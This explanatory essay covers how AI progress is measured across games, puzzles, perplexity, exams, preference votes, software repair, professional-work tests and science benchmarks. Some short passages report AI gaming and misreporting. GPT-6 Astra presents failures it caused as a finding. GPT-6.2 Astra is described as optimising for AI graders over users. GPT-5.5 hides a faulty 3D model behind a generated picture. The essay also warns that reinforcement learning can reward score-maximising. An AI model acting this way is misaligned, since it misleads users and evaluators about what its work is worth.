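When Ott and colleagues wrote, ideas already moved between areas. Researchers had applied convolutional networks, which had succeeded in vision, to text classification, and had later brought the transformer from language into vision. But they usually still had to train a separate model for the new task. If both vision and language had new records in the same month, the records probably came from two research projects.

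A developer can train one general-purpose model, run it on dozens of benchmarks in coding, science and vision, and publish all the scores on the same day. Many benchmarks in these areas allow this because they present questions as text or images, or set tasks that a model can carry out with tools.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had the best scores yet on nearly all the benchmarks it tested, with particular strength in software engineering, office work, vision and scientific research. The company's technical report describes a similar range for Claude Mythos 5, whose scores are broadly comparable.

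According to *Behold Mythos!*, the testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked Fable 5 first on its overall index and on several of the index's component tests, so the evidence for the model's breadth doesn't come only from its developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents a later version as a new high point in coding, finance and the sciences.

Suppose one model sets six records in each of five areas. The count by area would be the same if 30 teams had each set one of those 30 records. But if the developer had released the model three months later, most of the records would have come three months later in all five areas. Each area's total also depends on which tests the developer chose to run.

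Counting the separate models behind the records, as well as the records themselves, would distinguish 30 records set by one model from 30 records set by 30 different models. Models that share most of their training, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, should count as one.

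## Measuring progress in games

A count of records shows how often the frontier advanced, but not how large each advance was. The size is easier to measure in games because the rules determine who won and by how much. Researchers usually compare game-playing systems using matches against human champions, Elo ratings, or scores scaled to a human player's.

### Three measures of playing strength

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. The result is easy to understand, but five games is a small sample. If AlphaGo had only an even chance of winning each game, it would still have won at least four of the five 19% of the time. A match against one champion also can't rank earlier or later systems.

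The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, combines the results of many games. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. Player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. That gap of 327 points predicts that AlphaGo Zero would take 87% of the points, and it won their 100-game match 89–11.

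Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any predictions, so ratings from two separate groups of players aren't comparable unless something links the groups. The method also works outside games. Stanford HAI reports Elo-style ratings of chatbots, based on people's votes between them. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other, and a 25-point lead means an expected score of only 54%.

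Many video games have no opponent to rate, only points, and a thousand points may be a triumph in one game and trivial in another. Researchers therefore use a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent's normalised score is the number of points it scores above random button-pressing, as a percentage of the number a human tester scores above it. Random play therefore gives 0% and the tester's level gives 100%. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), DeepMind's agent scored 401.2 on the Atari game Breakout, the tester scored 31.8 and random play scored 1.7, so the agent's normalised score was 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must get past several traps before earning any points, the agent scored zero, the same as random play.

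The average over those two games is 664%, which makes the agent look far better than people, although it can't play one of them at all. Capping each game at 100% before averaging lowers the figure to 50%. The problem also affects averages over many games. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, averaged roughly 5,000% over 57 Atari games but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. Agent57 had a lower average but was the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57.

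That baseline is also fairly low. The tester in the 2015 study was a professional who had practised each game for about two hours, and human record holders score far higher on many of the games.

### Systems built for one game

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½–2½ in May 1997. Its chips examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers and chess advisers had largely written by hand. The match showed that fast enough search could beat the best human at chess, but the rules and chips worked only for chess.

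The 2015 Atari agent learned from the screen's pixels and the score. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for 49 games, and the agent reached at least 75% of a human tester's score on 29 of them. Although the method was general, each game needed its own trained network, so a network trained on Breakout couldn't play Pong.

Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach, and nobody had managed to write good rules for judging a position. AlphaGo instead relied on neural networks to judge positions and narrow its search. AlphaZero then applied AlphaGo Zero's self-play method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It needed only about four hours to learn chess and went on to defeat Stockfish, the strongest chess program, according to Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*

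AlphaZero still needed the rules in order to look ahead. MuZero instead learned to predict the results of its moves. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and could also play Atari games without being given their rules. It still needed separate training for each game.

Chess and Go players see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good move depends on what the opponent might hold and on what the opponent can infer from a bet. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) credits two systems, Libratus and Pluribus, with superhuman poker. Stratego players see even less, because the identities of the opponent's 40 pieces are hidden. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned the game through self-play, without search, by moving towards a strategy that no opponent could exploit. It reached the all-time top three on the online platform Gravon.

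StarCraft II and Dota 2 also hide information from players, who must choose among thousands of possible actions in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human StarCraft players, then trained against other versions of itself, some of which specialised in finding weaknesses. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 the same year, but the match was limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

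Diplomacy requires players to persuade each other, which none of the earlier systems had to do. Players negotiate alliances in private messages and then move at the same time. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a planner, which predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, with a language model that wrote messages to support those moves. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. It would have needed new training to negotiate about anything other than Diplomacy.

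### Games as tests of general-purpose models

Researchers now use games mostly to test models that weren't built to play them. In 2025, several language models played Pokémon on public livestreams. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, taking about 800 hours on its first full run. These results are a poor comparison of the two models because the developer of the Gemini run had written software that read information from the game's memory and helped the model find routes.

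Other researchers have collected games under a common set-up. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention SmartPlay, whose six games range from rock-paper-scissors to Minecraft, and GTBench, which has ten strategic tasks. On their own platform, Kaggle Game Arena, models play each other. It began with chess in August 2025, and in February 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf to test calculated risk and social deduction (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

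In the chess test, each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. A model receives the position and the earlier moves as text and replies with a move. It gets no list of legal moves and no outside tools, and it loses if it gives four illegal answers in a row. Poker involves much more luck, so each pair plays 20,000 hands. The models play every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping cards and seats the second time. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote, and two of them are werewolves who must avoid detection.

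In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the chess ratings with 1,325 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score 99.8% of the points in games between them. But in Stanford HAI's chatbot ratings for March 2026, Anthropic's next Opus model was slightly ahead of Google's best. A model can evidently have a large lead in chess without having one in general usefulness.

By November 2026 the platform had ten games, including checkers, bargaining and a word-association game for teams. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) combines the results into one rating and gives each game the same total weight, so that a game with many more matches doesn't dominate. It also rates 39 models on chess alone. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,648 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 1,437 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,315. Carbon's expected score against Astra is 77%.

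Claude Fable 5.2's rating is almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's in February, but the two ratings aren't directly comparable because each list sets its weakest model to zero and the lists cover different models. The ratings also have no human baseline, because only models play.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that head-to-head games resist saturation because the opponents improve too. This holds for chess, but less well for some of the newer games. Perfect play in checkers always leads to a draw, and the first player can always win Four in a Row. Two models that played perfectly would therefore tie over a pair of games in which each went first once, and neither could improve further.

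### How the models compare with chess engines

Chess offers the clearest comparison between general-purpose models and specialised systems. In April 2026 Stockfish had a rating of 3,652 on a standard list of chess programs, and Leela Chess Zero had 3,444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The same paper describes a DeepMind network with only 270 million parameters that reached 2,895 in fast online games without any search. (That rating comes from a different pool of players.)

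*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro against a version of Stockfish weakened to a rating of about 2,200. Over 20 games, the final positions were about level on average. If the rating scales for the weakened and full-strength versions matched exactly, which they probably don't, full-strength Stockfish would be about 1,450 points stronger, and a 2,200-rated player would score about one point against it in 4,000 games. The test also helped the model by giving it a set of legal moves to choose from.

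*ChessArena* (2026) found much weaker play. None of its 13 language models beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to random moves. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different models and gave them different amounts of help. Newer models such as Gemini 4 Carbon may well be stronger than either study suggests, but a rating against other language models doesn't measure how far they still trail Stockfish.

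The comparison would look very different if the models could use tools, because a model that could run Stockfish would play as well as Stockfish even if it had no chess ability of its own.

### Games with unknown rules

A model can learn about chess from its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, designed its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to make such knowledge much less useful. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 new games, which are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation tests leading models on 55 private ones and keeps another 55 for its competition.

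The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person takes h actions to complete a level and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, h / a)²

If a person takes 10 actions to finish a level, a model that takes 100 gets 1% for that level, and a model that takes 20 gets 25%. Later levels count more, and a model gets zero for any level it doesn't finish. It can't score above 100% on any game.

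The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The value of h is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average person would achieve.

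When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers were paid about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

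Much of the increase came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second version keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material, using features that the developer provides. The table compares the best scores ARC Prize lists with scores under the standard harness. For the three newer models, the standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

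| Model | Best listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |

The harness even changes which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best listed score, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the standard harness. The best listed scores saturate the benchmark, but the models' scores still differ clearly under the standard harness.

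OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when it reran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and got 38.3% instead of 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were fair but harnesses made for the benchmark were not. This distinction seems reasonable. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that deletes a model's reasoning after every move partly measures the effect of losing that reasoning.

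Harnesses made for the benchmark can have an even larger effect. In one early test, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games, but they did so by running Claude Fable 5 on the games where Claude Opus 4.8 had done badly and keeping the better score. The public games are also easier, and developers can study them in advance.

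ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores from 5.2% to 100% on the same public games. Readers can therefore learn very little about a model from a score without a description of the harness.

Developers can also train models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results only suggest that Opus 5 trained on similar games, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what it was trained on. Still, they are a reason to treat the ARC-AGI-3 scores as strong evidence about small puzzle games with fixed rules and weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general.

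### Agents in generated worlds

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional video games. It uses a Gemini model to interpret the screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it doesn't need access to the game's code. The first SIMA completed about 31% of a set of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first version's rate.

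DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from written descriptions. Such a model can create new worlds faster than any game studio, so it is harder for developers to train on the test in advance. But at its release in August 2025, Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, which is too short for a long game.

A generated world has no rules that determine who has won. For part of SIMA 2's training, a Gemini model set the tasks and judged the attempts. If researchers used the same method to measure progress, the scores would depend on the judge's accuracy as well as the player's skill.

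## Measuring progress in language and software work

Most language tasks have no rule for deciding which answer is best. Two good summaries of the same document, for example, can differ in almost every sentence. Researchers therefore measure what they can score, such as how well a model predicts text, how many exam questions it answers correctly, which of two answers people prefer, and whether a program works after the model repairs it.

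### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The calculation uses only the probability that it gave to the word that actually came. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on.

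If a model gives the words in "cats chase mice" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. These average −1.39, so the model's perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that was certain of every word and always right would have a perplexity of 1.

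Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or *loss*. In the example it is 1.39. Real models predict tokens rather than whole words. Developers test them on text held out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well from memory.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the third model gave it 47%. The improvement compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

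The figures measure how well the models predict OpenAI's internal code, which may differ from how well they predict English prose. Pachocki notes that code would be a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 because of their training data.

### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki published these figures in November 2026 to support a proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted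 to use it alongside other evaluations. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same compute, which gives a limit on loss a clear advantage over a limit on training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is more than five times 10^26 FLOP.

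Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, and so misses whatever the model learns there. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese site IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

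| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the measure, for example by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of pre-training and teaching the same skills later, which would keep the measured loss high. His third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

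Pachocki had already conceded the first point, writing that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. He and Kaplan both want several measures, so they mostly disagree about which should come first. Kaplan would rely on benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a developer uses a new model internally to build the next one.

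Evidence over longer periods supports Pachocki more. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on the capability index. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a large fall in loss and a large gain in ability can occur together because developers improve everything at once.

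Mowshowitz also points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Measured by loss alone, progress in language would have looked very small over that period, although the models had learned to reason through long problems. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

Comparing loss between companies is harder still, because they cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage of 1,000 bytes, and the natural logarithm of that probability is −200. If one model cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss in bits per byte gives both models 0.29, which is why Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that unit. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base, at 0.819,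 directly with OpenAI's models only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that even a fair comparison of loss would provide little evidence of whether a model's answers are true. If a text contains common mistakes, a model lowers its loss by predicting them.

### Exam questions

Exams test whether a model's answers are right. MMLU, published in 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Developers have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

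About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately reach is around 93%. Measured against that score, GPT-4.1 made less than half as many avoidable errors as GPT-4. Measured against 100%, it made only 28% fewer errors.

A model that scored 97% would probably have seen the answer key, because it would have to reproduce many of the key's mistakes. Researchers use the term *contamination* when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Contamination is hard to rule out for any test whose questions are on the internet.

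The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam to be much harder. Experts in over a hundred subjects wrote the questions, and the organisers rejected any that the leading models of the time could answer. The best score on the full set was 8% in the January 2025 paper that introduced the exam. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

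Most of that increase must be real, but two things inflate it. The organisers selected questions that the early models got wrong, so those models were bound to score badly. Claude Fable 5.2 also had tools, which the models of January 2025 didn't. If the tools include web search, a model may find an answer instead of working it out.

Selecting questions that models get wrong can also concentrate errors in the answer key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 90% of the other 970. Removing every question where the models' answers match the key leaves 97 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 24%. The actual exam seems to have had this problem in some subjects. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted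 the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in tests by Artificial Analysis in October 2026. The gap between 68% and 74.2% doesn't measure the effect of removing bad questions, because the two scores come from different models.

Faulty benchmarks are not unusual. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and found that one passed, three were flawed and four had too little published information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

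### Preference votes

An exam can only use questions with an agreed answer, which excludes most of what people ask chatbots to do. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses human votes instead. A user types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo-style ratings.

Users vote between two models' answers to their own requests, and because they keep bringing new ones, developers can't train models on the test in advance. But voters may not be able to judge which answer is more accurate. Somebody who asks for a summary of a long contract probably hasn't read the contract, and may prefer a confident, well-formatted summary to a more accurate one. If both models handle a request well, the vote depends mostly on tone. The small gaps at the top of the ratings could mean that the best models are equally capable, or that voters can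 no longer tell the difference.

Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had adapted for conversation ranked second on Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

Developers have also been able to test several unreleased versions privately. Suppose a company tries ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest-rated one will look about 15 points better than it is. That would matter a great deal at the top of the ranking, where the gaps are small.

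Researchers have used Arena ratings, which are based on votes by users of a chat website, as a rough measure of general ability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, from early 2025, predicted future ratings from models' release dates, then used those ratings to predict scores on SWE-bench and two other tests. The method depends on the ratings continuing to track models' ability to carry out long tasks, which voters rarely see.

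### Repairing software

SWE-bench is closer to paid work because its tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, then edits the code. It passes if the tests that failed before the change now pass and the project's other tests still pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which software engineers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

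The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to near 100% in a year, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. The benchmark is therefore saturated, and the last part of the rise is hard to interpret. The original fixes for its tasks are public, so models may have trained on them. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that its models often failed. More than half of those tasks had faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

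More than half of 138 tasks is at least 14% of the 500. A model that had never seen the fixes would find it hard to score much above 86% unless it guessed details that the report left out, so some of the rise to near 100% is probably due to contamination.

Models have kept improving on newer and harder tests. Claude Fable's score on FrontierSWE v2 rose from 56.3% with version 5.1 to 69.9% with version 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%.

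A single model's skill at software can also differ from its skill at other professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Passing the tests is also only part of a programmer's job. A repair can pass and still be so convoluted that the next programmer has to rewrite it. The model starts with a bug report that somebody has already written, and writing that report often takes longer than fixing the bug.

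### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to close this gap by giving models its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the percentage of each task's requirements they meet. The requirements are the same ones Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. At 100%, Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model. At any lower score, a person has to check the work and correct it. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

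That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experiment like that could meet most of the requirements and still mislead anyone who trusted it. The models generally did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

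In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round with six recent models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings.

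OpenAI reached the opposite ranking on another test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that a fallback model had handled. Those nine tasks are 7% of the test, enough to change the gap by several points but not enough to account for the 17-point gap Epoch AI found in the other direction.

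How the work is graded may explain part of it. Epoch AI's staff graded by hand, and Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but bad at working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and most user complaints about a new model fade or get fixed, but it fits Hong's results.

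The Remote Labor Index provides more evidence that human graders still matter. It tests whether models can complete freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with a picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. The 3D model was misshapen, which a grader who looked only at the picture would have missed.

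Epoch AI's test uses only a handful of tasks from one research group, so it can't represent office work in general, and people who grade attempts at their own jobs may be strict. The headline result also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Before publishing the October round, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, no model may meet the standard on any remaining task for years, even as Epoch AI hands over more of its work to models.

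## Measuring progress in mathematics and the natural sciences

Epoch AI's staff had to judge whether a model's work was good enough. In mathematics and the natural sciences, a proof or a measurement can often settle that question. Researchers in these fields measure progress in four ways: they set exam questions, compare predictions with later measurements, give AI agents research tasks, and look for results that nobody had found before.

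Apparent AI progress in science can vary greatly with the measure used. According to Stanford HAI, the best language models outscored human chemists on a chemistry exam, while leading models scored below 20% when trying to reproduce published astrophysics research. Both findings date from 2025.

### Exam questions

GPQA, a science exam from 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards doctorates wrote the questions and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. Other experts in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that experts tend to get right and other people tend to get wrong. By the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90% on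 it, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

GPQA Diamond is still useful for checking whether an AI system's ratings of its own output are reliable. Google's AI Co-scientist is a group of agents that propose hypotheses, debate them and give each one an Elo rating. It is hard to know whether a high rating means anything for a new hypothesis, because there is no answer key. Google's researchers therefore ran the system on GPQA Diamond, which has one. In a chart from Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), accuracy rises from about 60% for low-rated answers to about 80% for high-rated ones. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0, got about 69% on its own. The ratings seem to track accuracy, at least on questions that already have an answer.

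ChemBench has more than 2,700 chemistry questions, and 19 chemists answered some of them to provide a human baseline. The best models outscored the best of these chemists but struggled with some basic tasks, and these weaknesses are not visible in an average over thousands of questions.

How AI compares with people in physics depends on the exam. An agent called Physics Supernova scored 23.5 out of 30 on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, enough for 14th place among 406 participants. On PHYBench, a set of 500 original problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9% and human experts scored 61.9%. The Olympiad is for school students, so the two human baselines are quite different.

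### Predictions checked against measurements

Unlike exam questions, which can only cover what somebody already knows, predictions can be about things that nobody has measured yet or whose measurements are still secret.

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, works this way. Every two years its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not published. Entrants receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the chain, and predict where each one sits when the chain folds. The organisers overlay the prediction on the measured structure and calculate

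GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 85, 97 and 100, the score is 85.5.

In CASP, a recurring contest in predicting protein structures, a score of about 90 out of 100 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Some of the remaining difference between a prediction and the measured structure may then be error in the measurement. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, compared with about 59 for its predecessor in 2018. Later rounds have paid more attention to RNA and to groups of proteins that bind together, which are harder to predict.

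Weather forecasts can be checked within days, and AI models are compared with physics-based forecasts rather than with people. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 comparisons, each for one combination of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast was trained on earlier years and tested retrospectively on the weather of 2018. The European centre has since put AI models into daily use. Most such models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by conventional software. In 2025 Aardvark Weather became the first to replace the whole process, from raw observations to forecast.

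Some figures for AI weather forecasting are easy to misread. FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, but this measures only speed, since nobody can predict the weather on a particular day two months ahead. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 outperformed its predecessor on 99.9% of variables and lead times, which Stanford HAI describes as a "99.9% improvement over predecessor". The figure doesn't show how large the improvements were.

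Averages also give little weight to the rare storms that people most need to know about, and newer benchmarks such as ExEBench test extreme events separately. The method hardly works for climate, because nobody can check a projection for 2060 until that year.

### Research tasks for agents

Scientists spend much of their time finding papers, cleaning data and getting code to run. Several benchmarks from 2025 test agents on these tasks. The table shows the best scores that Stanford HAI lists.

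| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ReplicationBench | Reproduces the results of astrophysics papers | Under 20% |
| BixBench | Analyses real biological data | About 17% |
| UnivEARTH | Answers questions using satellite data | 33% |
| PaperArena | Answers questions that require several papers | 38.8% |
| AstaBench | Does research tasks from literature search to discovery | About 53% |

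Stanford HAI reports a human baseline only for PaperArena, on which experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. It is hard to judge how bad a score of 17% is on a benchmark without one, because a biologist who had never seen the data might not score 100% either.

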